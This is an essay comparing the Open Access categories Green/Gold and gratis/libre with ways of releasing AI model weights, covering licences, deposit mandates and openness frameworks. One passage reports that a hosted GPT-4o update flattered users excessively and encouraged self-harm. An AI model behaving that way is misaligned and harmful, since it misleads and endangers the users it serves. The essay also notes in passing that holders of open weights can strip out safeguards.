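# What "open" should mean for released AI models: a test of the Open Access distinctions between Green and Gold, gratis and libre

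## Open Access, model weights and the disputed word "open"

Open Access is the movement to put scholarly literature online free of charge and, in its founding statements of 2002 and 2003, free of most copyright restrictions on reuse. Its supporters came to see that "open" covered several things, and they named them separately. Green and Gold are the two routes by which an article becomes free, and gratis and libre are two levels of permission that readers get with it. AI companies now use "open" loosely for models that the public can download, even when nobody outside the company knows what went into them.

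The scholarly vocabulary may not help here. Nobody appears to have mapped Green and Gold onto model releases in detail, and articles and models differ in ways that may invalidate the comparison.

### The problem Open Access answered

According to the Association of Research Libraries, the average cost to its members of one serial (a journal or other periodical) rose by 167% between 1986 and 2005, while consumer prices rose by 78%. After inflation, a serial cost about 50% more in 2005 than in 1986. The libraries' spending on serials quadrupled, and by the end of the period they were buying 7% fewer books a year. They also bought 42% more serials, so not all of the extra spending went on higher prices, but the association noted that print and electronic purchases often duplicated each other.

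In *Removing the Barriers to Research* (2003), the philosopher Peter Suber described a newer "permission crisis" on top of the pricing crisis. Electronic journals came with licences and software locks, so a library that paid in full still could not own its copies, archive them indefinitely or lend them as it lent print.

Suber thought that free online distribution would solve both crises, and he based his argument on three facts. Scholars had published for three centuries in journals that paid them no royalties. The internet could distribute perfect copies worldwide at almost no cost. And authors who kept their copyright could consent to free distribution without any change in the law.

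Suber's case for Open Access covered research articles, because their authors write to be read and cited, and lose nothing when the price falls to zero. He did not extend it to music, films, software, or scholarly books whose authors hoped to earn from them. The same case gives a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars training a model no particular reason to release it. The distinctions between Green and Gold and between gratis and libre may still be useful, because they describe how a work becomes free and what people may then do with it, whatever the owner's reason for releasing it.

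### The three founding statements

On 14 February 2002, sixteen people from universities, foundations, publishers and library organisations signed the Budapest Open Access Initiative's *Read the Declaration*. It defined open access as "free availability on the public internet", with permission to read, download, copy, distribute, search and index the articles, or use them for any other lawful purpose, "without financial, legal, or technical barriers" beyond those of getting online. The only role it left for copyright was to give authors control over the integrity of their work and the right to proper credit. The initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* add that authors give up payment and may well keep their copyright.

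The signers recommended two ways to achieve open access, either of which would be enough. Scholars could deposit their refereed articles in open electronic archives, or journals could stop charging readers and cover their costs from other sources.

A meeting of biomedical researchers, funders, librarians and publishers in Maryland the following year produced a stricter definition. Under the *Bethesda Statement on Open Access Publishing* (2003), a work must meet two conditions. Its owners must grant everyone a "free, irrevocable, worldwide, perpetual right of access" and a licence to copy, distribute and adapt the work for "any responsible purpose". They must also deposit a complete version, with all supplemental materials, "immediately upon initial publication" in a suitable online repository backed by a university, scholarly society, government agency or similar body committed to long-term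 archiving. This made deposit, which had been one of two strategies in Budapest, part of the definition. An article available only on its publisher's own website would not qualify under any licence.

The *Berlin Declaration on Open Access to Knowledge in the Sciences and Humanities* (October 2003) repeats both conditions almost word for word, though it drops "perpetual" and the demand for immediate deposit. Its main addition is to count "raw data and metadata, source materials" and digital images as open access contributions, alongside research results. This matters for AI because the owner of a finished product often withholds the materials behind it.

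All three texts thus ask for no price and very few permission barriers. Two of them also ask for a copy in independent hands.

### What a language model consists of

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how training produces them. Text passes through layers of simple processing units, and each weight is the strength of a connection between units. When the model makes a mistake during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the next attempt. The first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A second stage adapts the resulting base model to a use, such as answering questions or writing code.

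Most of what the model has learned is in its weights, and there can be a great many of them. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters.

Model weights need software to run, and a developer can release or withhold each of the other parts separately. In May 2026 the G7's digital and technology ministers published a glossary of the main parts. The table is based on that glossary but adds documentation and a separate entry for architecture.

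| Part | What it is | What outsiders lack without it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The plan of the network: its layers and how they connect | The arrangement that the weights fit into |
| Weights | The numbers learned in training | The trained model itself |
| Deployment code | The code that runs the trained model, or lets standard software run it | A ready way to operate the model |
| Training code | The code that filters the data, trains the model and tests it, with all settings | The means to repeat or check the training |
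| Training data | The text and other material the model learned from | Direct knowledge of what shaped the model |
| Documentation | Technical reports, test results, descriptions of the model and its data | The developer's own account of the model |

There is no settled view on how finely to divide a model release into components. The G7 ministers class the architecture as training code, although running the weights also requires it. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a scheme for grading releases, sorts 16 components into data, code or documentation. It counts the weights as data, which is awkward for developers who release them under a software licence.

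A journal article has fewer separable parts than an AI model. Anyone who downloads the article has the complete published work, even if the laboratory notebooks remain unpublished. Model weights are an end product, and a person who downloads them may learn little about how the model was made.

### Hosted and downloadable models

Most people use a model through a hosted service and never hold its weights. They type into an app, or their software sends requests through a programming interface, and the developer's computers send back the answer. Bengio and colleagues distinguish between a model and a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and filters on inputs and outputs.

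The difference matters a good deal to anyone who needs to know what they are using, though hardly at all to a casual user. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) explains why, using scientific research as the test case.

Hosted models change, sometimes without notice. On one test of identifying prime numbers, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since withdrawn both of those versions of GPT-3.5, so nobody can rerun the experiment. A downloaded copy of a model stays the same for as long as somebody keeps it.

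A hosted service may add hidden instructions to the user's question, search the web or filter the reply, and an outsider cannot separate the model's contribution from the rest. With the weights, a researcher can run the model without these additions. The researcher can also see what a hosted service usually hides, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word and the activity inside the network. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that research on a model's internal mechanisms is impossible with a fully closed model and only sometimes possible with weights alone, because some questions also need the training data or code.

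Outside the laboratory, people who hold the weights can run the model on their own machines and keep sensitive records off other companies' servers. They can retrain it on new material, for instance to serve a minority language that the developer neglected. They can also share copies. Some developers let customers retrain a hosted model through the programming interface, but the developer sees what those customers do and can stop them.

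Someone with the weights can also strip out the safeguards, and the developer cannot take the model back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of the hosted GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b because it published the weights, and people were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month.

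So a downloadable model gives its users a kind of control that no hosted service offers. But they can't rebuild it from scratch without the training code and the data, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out.

### One release, several questions

Many developers and journalists nonetheless call such releases "open source", a software term that implies much more than being able to download the model. "There's been a lot of mixing up between the two," the Stanford computer scientist James Landay told Krywko. The Open Source Initiative, whose definition of open source software is the standard one, asks for an account of a model's training data. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases, and none came with such an account. The G7 ministers concede that the meaning of these terms "remains contested". They ask anyone who calls an AI open to state, at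 a minimum, which components are available and whether restrictions apply.

An imaginary release shows how many different things the word "open" has to cover. A company launches a language model as a paid hosted service. Three months later it posts the model's weights online, with the code to run them. The licence lets anyone use and modify the model, except firms with more than 100 million users. The company keeps the training data private.

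Recent releases resemble this imaginary case. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 first and said the weights would follow about ten days later. According to Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), a Chinese business report on model makers who no longer want everyone to use their work free, K3's licence requires companies that sell access to the model to have a separate agreement once their total revenue passes $20 million in any twelve months. A large cloud company could exceed that threshold on its first day of hosting K3, because it counts all of the company's revenue and not just what it earns from the model. Meta's Muse Spark Open, released in October 2026, also has a revenue limit. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thinks it is probably a version of Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. Meta already had Muse Spark 1.3 when it released the open model, whereas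 the imaginary company is more generous and posts the same model that it sells.

Whether the imaginary model is open depends on who is judging it and when. A hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own servers would probably call it open, if it can afford the hardware. A social network with 200 million users would not, and neither would a researcher who wants to check whether the questions in a public exam were in the training data. In the second month after launch, when the weights were still only on the company's servers, none of them would have called it open.

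They disagree because each is asking something different. At least five questions are involved, and governments that write "open" into laws and policies have to decide which of them count:

- Route and deposit: who hands out the copies, and does anyone independent of the developer keep one?
- Permission to reuse: what may people do with the model once they have it, and whom does the licence leave out?
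- Completeness: which of the parts in the table come with the weights?
- Practical access: what does it cost to run the model, on what machines, and how long must the public wait for it?
- Irreversibility: what follows from the fact that nobody can recall the copies?

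## How Open Access separated route from permission

The Budapest statement of 2002 used the phrase "open access" for two strategies and two kinds of freedom. Its supporters took six years to settle on separate names for them. They named the strategies first, using colours from a list of publishers.

### Green and Gold

RoMEO, a British project of the early 2000s, sorted publishers by whether they let authors put their own papers online, and gave each group a colour. By 2004 so many colours were in use that a librarian at Johns Hopkins University asked an online forum what they all meant. The forum's moderator, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, replied in *Definition of Green and Gold Publishers (and Journals)* (2004) that only two of them mattered much.

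A green publisher permits its authors to "self-archive", or deposit the full text on a free public website. The permission may cover the preprint (the draft before peer review), the postprint (the refereed and accepted version) or both. The newer RoMEO list used green, blue, yellow and white for the possible combinations, but Harnad would have used paler and brighter shades of green. A gold publisher itself puts all its articles online free of charge. It also lets authors post their own copies, so every gold journal is also green.

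Harnad derived two roads to Open Access from these colours, matching the two Budapest strategies. On the Green road, the author publishes in a journal that may charge its readers, and then deposits a copy. The journal only has to allow the deposit. On the Gold road, the author only has to choose a gold journal, which makes the article free to read and must find income other than subscriptions. Harnad advised taking the Gold road whenever a suitable journal existed and the Green road otherwise.

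Harnad, Brody and colleagues (2004) reported in *The Access/Impact Problem and the Green and Gold Roads to Open Access* that only 5% of journals were gold and over 90% were green, yet authors had self-archived only 10–20% of articles. The obstacle on the Green road was therefore that authors were not depositing their articles, and the paper urged universities and funders to require them to do so.

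Harnad and his co-authors thought that people equated Open Access with free journals because they confused the high price of journals with a separate problem, that researchers could not read most of what other researchers published. Even if publishers sold all 25,000 journals at cost, almost no university could afford most of them, so cheaper journals would not give everyone access. In a 2008 update, Harnad and colleagues added the case of the *Journal of High Energy Physics*, which began as a free journal but started charging after a few years to cover its costs. All of its articles stayed free because every author deposited a copy.

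From the start, "Green" could describe either a journal that lets authors deposit their articles or an article that somebody has deposited. Harnad (2011) complained in *Re: Green OA Impact Advantage* that people still confused the two. A publisher could also tighten its restrictions on depositing and still count as Green. *Tracking twelve years of changes to journal publisher self-archiving policies* followed 107 publishers from 2004 to 2015. The number that allowed some form of self-archiving rose by 12%, while restrictions on how, where and when authors could do it rose by 119%, 190% and 1,000% respectively.

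### Price barriers and permission barriers

The labels "green" and "gold" do not indicate whether a reader may translate an article, print it in a course pack or run software over ten thousand like it. In April 2008 the chemist Peter Murray-Rust, who wanted to analyse articles with software, wrote on his blog that the difference between green and gold was about permissions. Suber and others corrected him. Murray-Rust conceded the point in *A better interpretation of "green" and "gold"* (2008), but he also called the colours "operationally almost useless for a reader", who does not care how an article got online and needs to know what she can do with it.

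Suber had already distinguished price barriers from permission barriers in 2003, but he had no names for the kinds of access that resulted from removing them. By 2008 this had put him at odds with Harnad. Most of the movement's successes, including most funders' policies, had removed only price barriers, although all three founding statements required removing permission barriers too. Harnad concluded that the definition of Open Access needed updating because it excluded most Green articles. Suber, the main drafter of the Budapest statement, wanted to leave the definition unchanged.

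Harnad also argued that universities could agree quickly on a rule that every author must deposit a free copy. If the rule also demanded reuse rights, fewer universities would adopt it, and those that did would let authors opt out, as Harvard had. Readers might then get neither free copies nor reuse rights. He expected reuse rights to follow once everything was free to read.

The two men found that they disagreed about little except the label. In *Strong and Weak OA*, Suber (2008) announced on 29 April that they would use "weak OA" for removing price barriers alone and "strong OA" for removing both price and permission barriers. They soon regretted these terms. Bernard Rentier, the rector of the University of Liège, warned that other rectors would be much harder to win over to a policy if its result was officially called "weak".

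By August, Suber had chosen replacement terms, which he explained in *Gratis and Libre Open Access* (2008). He thought people had objected to the connotations of "weak", not to its new definition, so he looked for words with few associations. He took "gratis" and "libre" from the free software movement, which used them to distinguish "free as in beer" from "free as in speech". He called the choice personal and provisional.

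The boundary between gratis and libre access depends on copyright law. Anyone may copy a short excerpt without asking under "fair use" or its local equivalent. Copying and sharing a whole article usually exceeds these limits, so the reader has to ask permission, take a legal risk or give up the idea. Suber calls this a permission barrier, even if the owner would have said yes. Gratis access removes only the price, while libre access also removes at least one permission barrier, either because the owner has granted a licence in advance or because the copyright has expired.

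### The four combinations

In *Green/Gold OA and Gratis/Libre OA*, Suber crossed the two pairs in a four-cell table to show that the new pair, gratis/libre, did not duplicate the old one, green/gold. He only numbered the cells, but examples are easy to supply.

| | Gratis | Libre |
|---|---|---|
| **Green** | Manuscripts in PubMed Central under the 2008 deposit rule of the US National Institutes of Health | Articles in Harvard's repository, DASH, under the university's 2008 policy |
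| **Gold** | Free journals that reserve all rights, as most did in 2012 | Journals of PLOS and BioMed Central, which require only that users credit the author |

The two Green examples differ sharply for anyone in Murray-Rust's position. Open Access News, Suber's blog, reported that researchers were frustrated because they could read the manuscripts in PubMed Central but not download them for text mining. Harvard's terms expressly allow text mining and copying for teaching.

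An article can be both Green and Gold, and many are, because authors can deposit papers that a journal already gives away. By contrast, libre adds to gratis rather than replacing it, so every libre article is also free of charge.

### Why libre was easier for journals

A repository rarely owns the copyright in what it holds, so it can pass on only the permissions it receives from the copyright holder, often the publisher of a subscription journal. Suber (2012), in *The rise of libre open access*, noted that most such publishers allowed gratis copies in repositories and that nearly all of these refused libre ones. They refused because they had subscriptions to protect. A Gold journal can require an open licence for publication, and if somebody has already paid its costs, it loses no sales by letting others redistribute the article.

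Most Gold journals did not use this freedom. In May 2012 the Directory of Open Access Journals, the standard register of free journals, listed 7,774 titles. Only 28% used any licence from Creative Commons, a non-profit whose standard licences let authors grant permissions in advance, and roughly 70% offered no open licence. In the British branch of the repository PubMed Central, the share of articles with an open licence had risen from 33% in 2009 to 41% in 2010. Suber found it "unexpected and disappointing" that Gold had the lower percentage, since it faced fewer obstacles.

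He compares a share of journals with a share of articles, which probably makes Gold look worse than it was. Murray-Rust, who counted articles, had the impression in 2008 that all the major Gold publishers allowed reuse. Both could be right, since a few large publishers with open licences can publish more articles than hundreds of small journals without them.

### Libre as a range

When Suber asked Gold journals why they reserved all rights, the most common answer was to prevent commercial use. He replied that a non-commercial licence would do that and still let readers copy, share and adapt the article for other purposes. Such a licence counts as libre, as does one that permits every use except adaptation, although neither meets the Budapest definition. An article can be made free of charge in only one way, but its owner can grant or withhold many permissions, so "libre" covers everything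 from a single extra permission to the public domain.

That breadth is the term's weakness. By 2012 some activists wanted to reserve "libre" for the most permissive licences, as the free software movement had always done. Suber admitted the mismatch but kept the wide sense because he still needed a word for "more free than gratis".

He recommended naming the licence when more precision was needed. The policies of the Wellcome Trust, a large British funder of medical research, show why. From 2007 it required libre access whenever it paid a journal's fee, and it accepted a non-commercial licence, CC BY-NC. In 2012 it announced that it would accept only CC BY, which allows any use as long as the user credits the author. Both policies required libre access, so a publisher could not have learned of the change from the word "libre" alone.

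In 2004 Suber held that "open access" should mean only libre access. By 2008 he had given up that fight as "unwinnable", and he argued that new terms for the narrower cases would work as well. People still use "carbohydrate" alongside "simple carbohydrate" and "complex carbohydrate", and a general word is useful when a new journal announces that it is free but doesn't mention a licence. People could use the new terms without first agreeing on what "open access" meant, and the founding definition could stay as it was.

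Suber's terms work well for people who want to be understood, but do less about those who profit from being vague. In *Green and Gold Open Access?*, Murray-Rust (2011) suspected that several publishers benefited from the confusion and might be encouraging it with odd terminology and poor labelling. He argued that if an author pays $3,000 to make an article "Open Access", the publisher owes her a clear statement of what she has bought. Suber's terms let her ask whether the access is gratis or libre, but they don't oblige the publisher to answer.

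### Six columns in place of one label

To make the answers easier to compare, the publisher PLOS, the library coalition SPARC and the Open Access Scholarly Publishers Association (OASPA) issued a guide called "HowOpenIsIt?". Its final text dates from 19 October 2012 (Price, 2012, *PLOS, SPARC, and OASPA Release Final Version of Open Access Spectrum Guide*). *Open Access Spectrum (OAS)*, by the same three organisations, calls "Is It Open Access?" a "deceptively simple question". The guide is a grid for rating journals on six matters, each with its own column of several steps from closed to open. The table shows the two ends and one step between them from the revised version, SPARC's *HowOpenIsIt?* (2014).

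| Column | Open | Part of the way | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader rights | All articles free on publication | All articles free within six months | Readers pay for every article |
| Reuse rights | CC BY or similar | A non-commercial licence | Nothing beyond fair use |
| Copyright | The author keeps it, without restrictions | The author gets limited rights to reuse the work | The publisher keeps it, and the author gets only fair use |
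| Author posting | Any version, anywhere, at once | Some version, after a delay | None |
| Automatic posting | The journal places every article in trusted outside repositories at once | The same within twelve months | None |
| Machine readability | Text, data and citations through a programming interface | Software may crawl the text with permission | No full text for software to crawl |

The grid splits what Harnad called Green between two columns, one for what authors may post and one for what the journal itself sends to outside repositories. Harnad's Gold corresponds roughly to the top of the first column. The grid treats reuse as a scale, much as Suber had described it, with a non-commercial licence one step below CC BY. A journal can be at the top of one column and the bottom of another, for example if all its articles are free to read but none may be reused. The grid has no column for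 what authors pay, so a journal can reach the top of all six columns whatever it charges them.

Later users turned the grid back into a single score. *Measuring the Degrees of Openness of Scholarly Journals* describes how a team scored 1,005 journals from 0 to 100. These scores make journals easy to rank, but a text miner cannot tell from a score of 60 whether software may read the articles.

### Hybrid, bronze and diamond

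Two colours were soon too few to describe publishing practice. A "hybrid" journal charges for subscriptions but makes individual articles free to read if someone pays a fee for them. A "diamond" or "platinum" journal is free to read and charges authors nothing.

*The state of OA* (Piwowar, Priem and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term "bronze" for articles that are free on the publisher's website without an identifiable licence. Many of these came from subscription journals that release articles after a delay. In a small sample that Piwowar and colleagues inspected by hand, nearly half came from journals that made all their articles free but stated no licence and were not listed in the Directory of Open Access Journals. Readers of a bronze article have no reuse rights and often cannot know whether it will stay free.

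With these additions, the labels no longer described only the venue. Hybrid, bronze and diamond articles all reach readers through the journal, which puts them on the Gold side in Harnad's scheme. Bronze indicates that an article has no licence, and diamond that there is no fee.

Piwowar and colleagues checked a random sample of 100,000 journal articles from all years and found 28% of them free to read. Bronze made up 16% of the sample, Green 5%, hybrid 4% and Gold 3%. Newer articles were free more often, so the table uses the study's figures for 2015. It also shows the newest available figures, for 2025, from the *OA Dashboard* of STM, the trade association of scientific, technical and medical publishers.

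| Label | Piwowar and colleagues, articles from 2015 | STM, articles from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | 11.3% | 44%, with hybrid included |
| Hybrid | 9.4% | (counted as Gold) |
| Bronze | 17.6% | 3% |
| Green, with no free copy from the publisher | 6.3% | 3% |
| Not free | 55.3% | 50% |

Gold and hybrid together went from about 21% to 44% in ten years. The two counts draw on different databases, and STM's includes conference papers, but these differences are unlikely to explain a doubling. The fall in bronze is harder to interpret. According to STM's *Methodology & Notes*, a 2024 rule change in the database behind its figures moved about two million items from bronze to hybrid or Gold, or from hybrid to Gold, though the articles themselves had not changed.

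The low figures for Green leave out some deposited articles. Both counts put each article under one label and give the publisher's copy priority, so a deposited article from a Gold journal counts only as Gold. Piwowar and colleagues call these hidden deposits "shadowed" Green and value them as a safety net in case a publisher withdraws its free copy. STM says its latest Green figure may also change as embargoes expire.

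Still, *Funders' open access mandates* (Céspedes, Hare and colleagues, 2026), which examined nearly 29 million papers published since 2009, found that the share free only through a repository, the Green route, rose steadily until 2021 and then levelled off, while Gold and hybrid kept growing. One likely reason is that many libraries now sign contracts that combine subscriptions with their authors' publishing fees, which makes paying for a free article easier than depositing one. Publishers' policies would allow over 80% of research to be free through repositories, but authors don't use most of that permission, just as they didn't in 2004. Harnad's prediction that reuse rights would follow universal Green remains untested, because Green never became universal.

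### How "gold" drifted towards "author pays"

The meaning of "gold" was already changing before Suber published his table in August 2008. That day, the editor of *Information Research*, a journal free to both authors and readers, wrote in *Another OA categorisation* (2008) that he kept "Gold" for journals that charge authors, because officials had come to understand it that way. He called journals like his own "Platinum". He thought Suber meant the same thing by libre Gold, but Suber explained in the comments that a journal with no fees could be either gratis or libre.

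Harnad fought the extra metals. In *Paid Gold OA Versus Free Gold OA* he argued that the colours existed to show whether the author or the publisher had made an article free, and that a colour for every way of paying would obscure this. Some researchers still follow him. Simard, Ghiasi and colleagues (2022), in *National differences in dissemination and use of open access literature*, define Gold journals as ones that may or may not charge authors. Others have made the fee part of the definition:

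- *The open access coverage of OpenAlex, Scopus and Web of Science* (2024) treats diamond and gold as separate classes, and finds over 12,500 diamond journals and over 6,500 gold ones in the database OpenAlex. In Harnad's sense all of these are gold, and about two-thirds of them charge authors nothing.
- *APCs and citation impact of Gold OA articles authored by Ukrainian scholars* (2025) separates gold journals, which charge a fee, from diamond journals, which do not.
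- *Estimating global article processing charges paid to 14 publishers for open access* (2026) defines a gold journal as one in which every article can incur a fee.

STM's 44% follows none of these definitions. It includes hybrid articles, for which someone normally paid a fee, and probably diamond articles, which authors publish for free. It excludes free articles without a Creative Commons licence, which STM counts as bronze. STM's definition therefore leaves Suber's gratis Gold cell, which held most free journals in 2012, nearly empty in its figures.

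The colours did little to reduce confusion. In *Re: The Green and Gold Roads to Open Access*, Goodman (2004) was already protesting that outsiders did not understand them. Harnad himself, in an April 2008 post, called freedom from permission barriers "Gold OA" for simplicity, adding "it's not, but it'll do". The word "gold" also suggests money rather than journals.

"Gratis" and "libre" describe what they name better than "Green" and "Gold" do, and Murray-Rust was using both pairs correctly by 2011. But the meaning of "libre" has drifted too. Piwowar and colleagues describe it as "quite similar" to the Budapest definition, although Suber had written that Budapest was only one kind of libre access. The names of the licences have kept their meanings best. CC BY-NC refers to a published text that anyone can look up, and using the name loosely doesn't widen the licence's terms.

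## Route and deposit: what Green and Gold could mean for a model

An article is Green when a repository supplies the free copy and Gold when the journal does. Applying these terms to AI models requires deciding what counts as the repository and what counts as the journal. The distinction could depend on which website distributes the files, how much of the model they include, or whether the developer also sells something better. The test for each option is whether a funder or regulator would ever have reason to treat the two resulting classes differently.

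### The repository and the developer's own site

Under a literal reading of the terms, a model is Green if its developer uploads it to a public repository and Gold if the developer offers it on its own site. But most developers use the same repository, the Hub, a website where anyone can post and download models. Hugging Face, the American company that runs it, counted more than 2 million public models and 13 million users in 2025 (*State of Open Source on Hugging Face*, 2026).

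Meta released a small model called Muse Glimmer in August 2026. It posted compressed versions to the Hub under its own account, and the *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) describes them. Glimmer is Green by location, but its owner published it, which is what Gold means.

In publishing, it mattered where a paper was held because different organisations ran the journal and the repository. If the journal started charging, the repository still had its copy. A developer's page on the Hugging Face Hub doesn't give this protection. Hugging Face announced in *You can now delete a model from the website!* that anyone who uploads a model can permanently remove it from the settings page.

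A rule that preferred the Hub to a company's own site would therefore give the public little beyond a more convenient download page. A rule requiring a copy that the developer cannot delete would be worth having, but an ordinary upload to the Hub would not satisfy it.

### Weights alone and complete releases

Because "Gold" sounds like a prize, people may be tempted to reserve it for the most generous releases. They would call a model Green if the developer published only the weights, and Gold if the developer also published the training code and data. Rule-makers have reason to care about this difference, because outsiders need the code and data to check how the developer trained the model.

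How much of a model is released has nothing to do with route. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models without their training data, while the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, released its OLMo models with both the data and the training code. Both put their models on the Hugging Face Hub. Similarly, a Green article and a Gold article can contain exactly the same text. If "Gold" also meant a release that included data and training code, a university's mirror of all of OLMo on its own servers would be Green by route and "Gold" by content, and nobody could tell from the colour which was meant.

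Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, made almost the same distinction without using the terms Green and Gold. They used "open-access AI" for models like Meta's Llama, whose weights are public, and kept "open source" for models that also come with their training data, code and settings. They made this distinction because weights allow only adjustments to a model. They argued that even a brilliant engineer outside Meta could not have used Llama 2 to build Llama 3.

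BigScience, a large research collaboration, had already called its model BLOOM "open-access" in the title of the paper that introduced it. Open access also partly inspired the Model Openness Framework.

Nobel and colleagues use "open-access AI" for models that fall short of open source. The phrase fits what many people now understand by open access, which is being able to get something without paying. It fits the founding statements of open access badly, because they also ask for broad reuse rights. Nobel and colleagues' main example, Llama 3.2, had a licence that shut out companies with more than 700 million monthly users. A librarian who took the phrase literally would expect more than Llama offers, and would also wonder who was keeping a copy.

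*Untangling AI Openness* (2026), a later article by the same three scholars, coined "open spectrum AI" for systems that are open to some degree and assessed eight components separately, including the weights, the data and the people who do the work. This describes a release more accurately than any single label, but it provides no short name for a model whose weights are public and whose data is not.

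### A free model beside a paid one

The closest comparison is with the author's accepted manuscript, which sits in a repository while the publisher sells the final version. The *Untangling* article shows how little someone who reads only the manuscript can miss. Nobel and colleagues put a manuscript online in August 2025 under the title *Unbundling AI Openness*, and the *Wisconsin Law Review* published it the next year. The published version changes "Unbundling" to "Untangling" in the title and "Deepseek-R1" to "DeepSeek" in the opening lines of the abstract.

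Developers often give away one model and sell another. On this reading, the free model in such a pair is Green, and a model that was free from the start, with no better version for sale, is Gold. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, as distilled from Meta's larger Muse model, meaning that Meta trained it on the larger model's output. Meta at first kept that larger model, Muse Spark, closed and, according to RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, called it "not suitable for open sourcing". OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, two days before it launched GPT-5.

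| Free copy | What the owner was selling | How the two are related |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted manuscript | The journal's version | The same work before copy-editing and layout |
| Kimi K3 weights | Kimi K3 as a hosted service | The same model |
| Muse Spark Open | Muse Spark 1.3 | Probably the previous version with extra safety training |
| Muse Glimmer | Muse Spark | A smaller model that learned from the larger one |
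| gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5 | A separate model |

Only Kimi K3 is really like the manuscript. A funder can accept a manuscript in place of the published article because a reader can check and cite the same findings in either. If a hospital's chatbot ran on Muse Spark, a regulator who wanted outsiders to test that model could not accept Glimmer instead, because the tests would only show how Glimmer behaves. Glimmer might work very well for other purposes, such as giving small firms a decent model to build on.

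So a rule might well treat these classes differently, but "Green" would be a poor name for the first, because it would cover both a model identical to the paid one and a model that merely comes from the same company. RedMonk, an analyst firm, describes an even more confusing case. Alibaba released two versions of Qwen 3.8-Max under the same name, one with 27 billion parameters under a standard open source licence and one with 2.4 trillion parameters under a restrictive licence.

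The Gold half of the comparison is more useful because it raises the question of who pays. A developer that gives its best model away has to find income elsewhere, as a Gold journal does. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, said, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." RedMonk identifies several sources of funding for developers that do. Nvidia gives away models and sells the chips that run them, IBM sells consulting, Google and Meta sell advertising, and the Chinese government subsidises its developers through funds including one of $8 billion.

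Any of these sources of money can end or shift to other uses. Meta released the weights of Llama and then kept Muse Spark closed. OpenAI eventually released GPT-2, kept GPT-3 closed, and released gpt-oss five years later. People who downloaded Llama still have it, just as the articles in the *Journal of High Energy Physics* stayed free after the journal began to charge. The Green copy always served partly as insurance against such changes, and that function applies to models better than the term "Green" does.

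### Why authors needed a right to deposit

The three comparisons leave out why the Green road existed. A researcher who publishes in a subscription journal usually gives the publisher her copyright or an exclusive licence. She can then post her own article only with the publisher's permission and on its conditions.

Research funders found a way round this, which was to get their conditions in before the publisher's. Plan S, which a group of mostly European funders launched in 2018, requires immediate Open Access to the articles that their grants pay for. In 2020 the group added a "rights retention strategy":

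1. The researcher accepts, as a condition of the grant, that any accepted manuscript will carry an open licence, normally CC BY.
2. She states this in the manuscript when she submits it, so that the publisher knows.
3. If the publisher later asks for exclusive rights, the open licence already exists, and she can deposit the manuscript on the day of publication.

Harvard's 2008 policy used the same ordering, with the university in place of the funder. Publishers disliked the strategy. Its weakness is that a journal can refuse the paper, or ask the author to sign a contract with an embargo that contradicts her grant. If she signs, she has made two incompatible promises and must deal with the consequences herself.

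The US National Institutes of Health, the largest public funder of biomedical research, let publishers delay the free copy of a paper for up to twelve months under its 2008 policy. Since 1 July 2025, authors must submit each manuscript to PubMed Central when a journal accepts it, and the public can read it there as soon as the journal publishes the article. The agency doesn't need the publisher's consent because grantees give the government a licence when they accept funding. It doesn't require an open licence for readers, so its policy is gratis Green, whereas Plan S aims for libre Green.

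Both rules were designed for cases where a publisher controls the public's access to an author's work. A company that trains a model normally has no such publisher. Its staff work under contracts that give the results to the company, and it holds whatever rights there are in the weights. RedMonk notes that the law has not settled whether copyright covers weights. Nobody is stopping OpenAI from posting the weights of GPT-5, but it would rather sell access.

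Authors lose nothing under a deposit mandate, but a company forced to deposit its best model would lose the product it depends on for income. Such a mandate would be more like telling a subscription journal to stop charging than telling an author to post her manuscript, and no research funder has had the power to make a journal stop charging.

The Plan S and NIH rules also both secure the author's right to post the article and require her to post it. Under the NIH rules, the copy goes to a government library that will look after it. With models, each of these three jobs involves different people.

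### Who can be required to deposit

The parallel with publishing is closest where public money pays for the training, because the funder can set conditions before the model exists. Apertus, for example, was built by two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, and trained on a public machine. In September 2025 they released the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data. The French National Centre for Scientific Research supported BLOOM, which was trained on a French public supercomputer (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025, *If open source is to win, it must go public*).

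OLMo is a mixed case. The Allen Institute, which develops it, began with money from Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation committed $75 million, and Nvidia $77 million, to a project the institute leads to build open models for science.

A funder of such models could copy most of the NIH rule. It would have to specify what must be deposited (perhaps the final weights and the code to run them), when and where. The rule would change little for the makers of Apertus and OLMo, since openness was the purpose of their projects. It would matter more to companies that take public support and also sell products. South Korea, for example, has picked five organisations, including the AI arms of LG, SK Telecom and Naver, to produce competitive national models.

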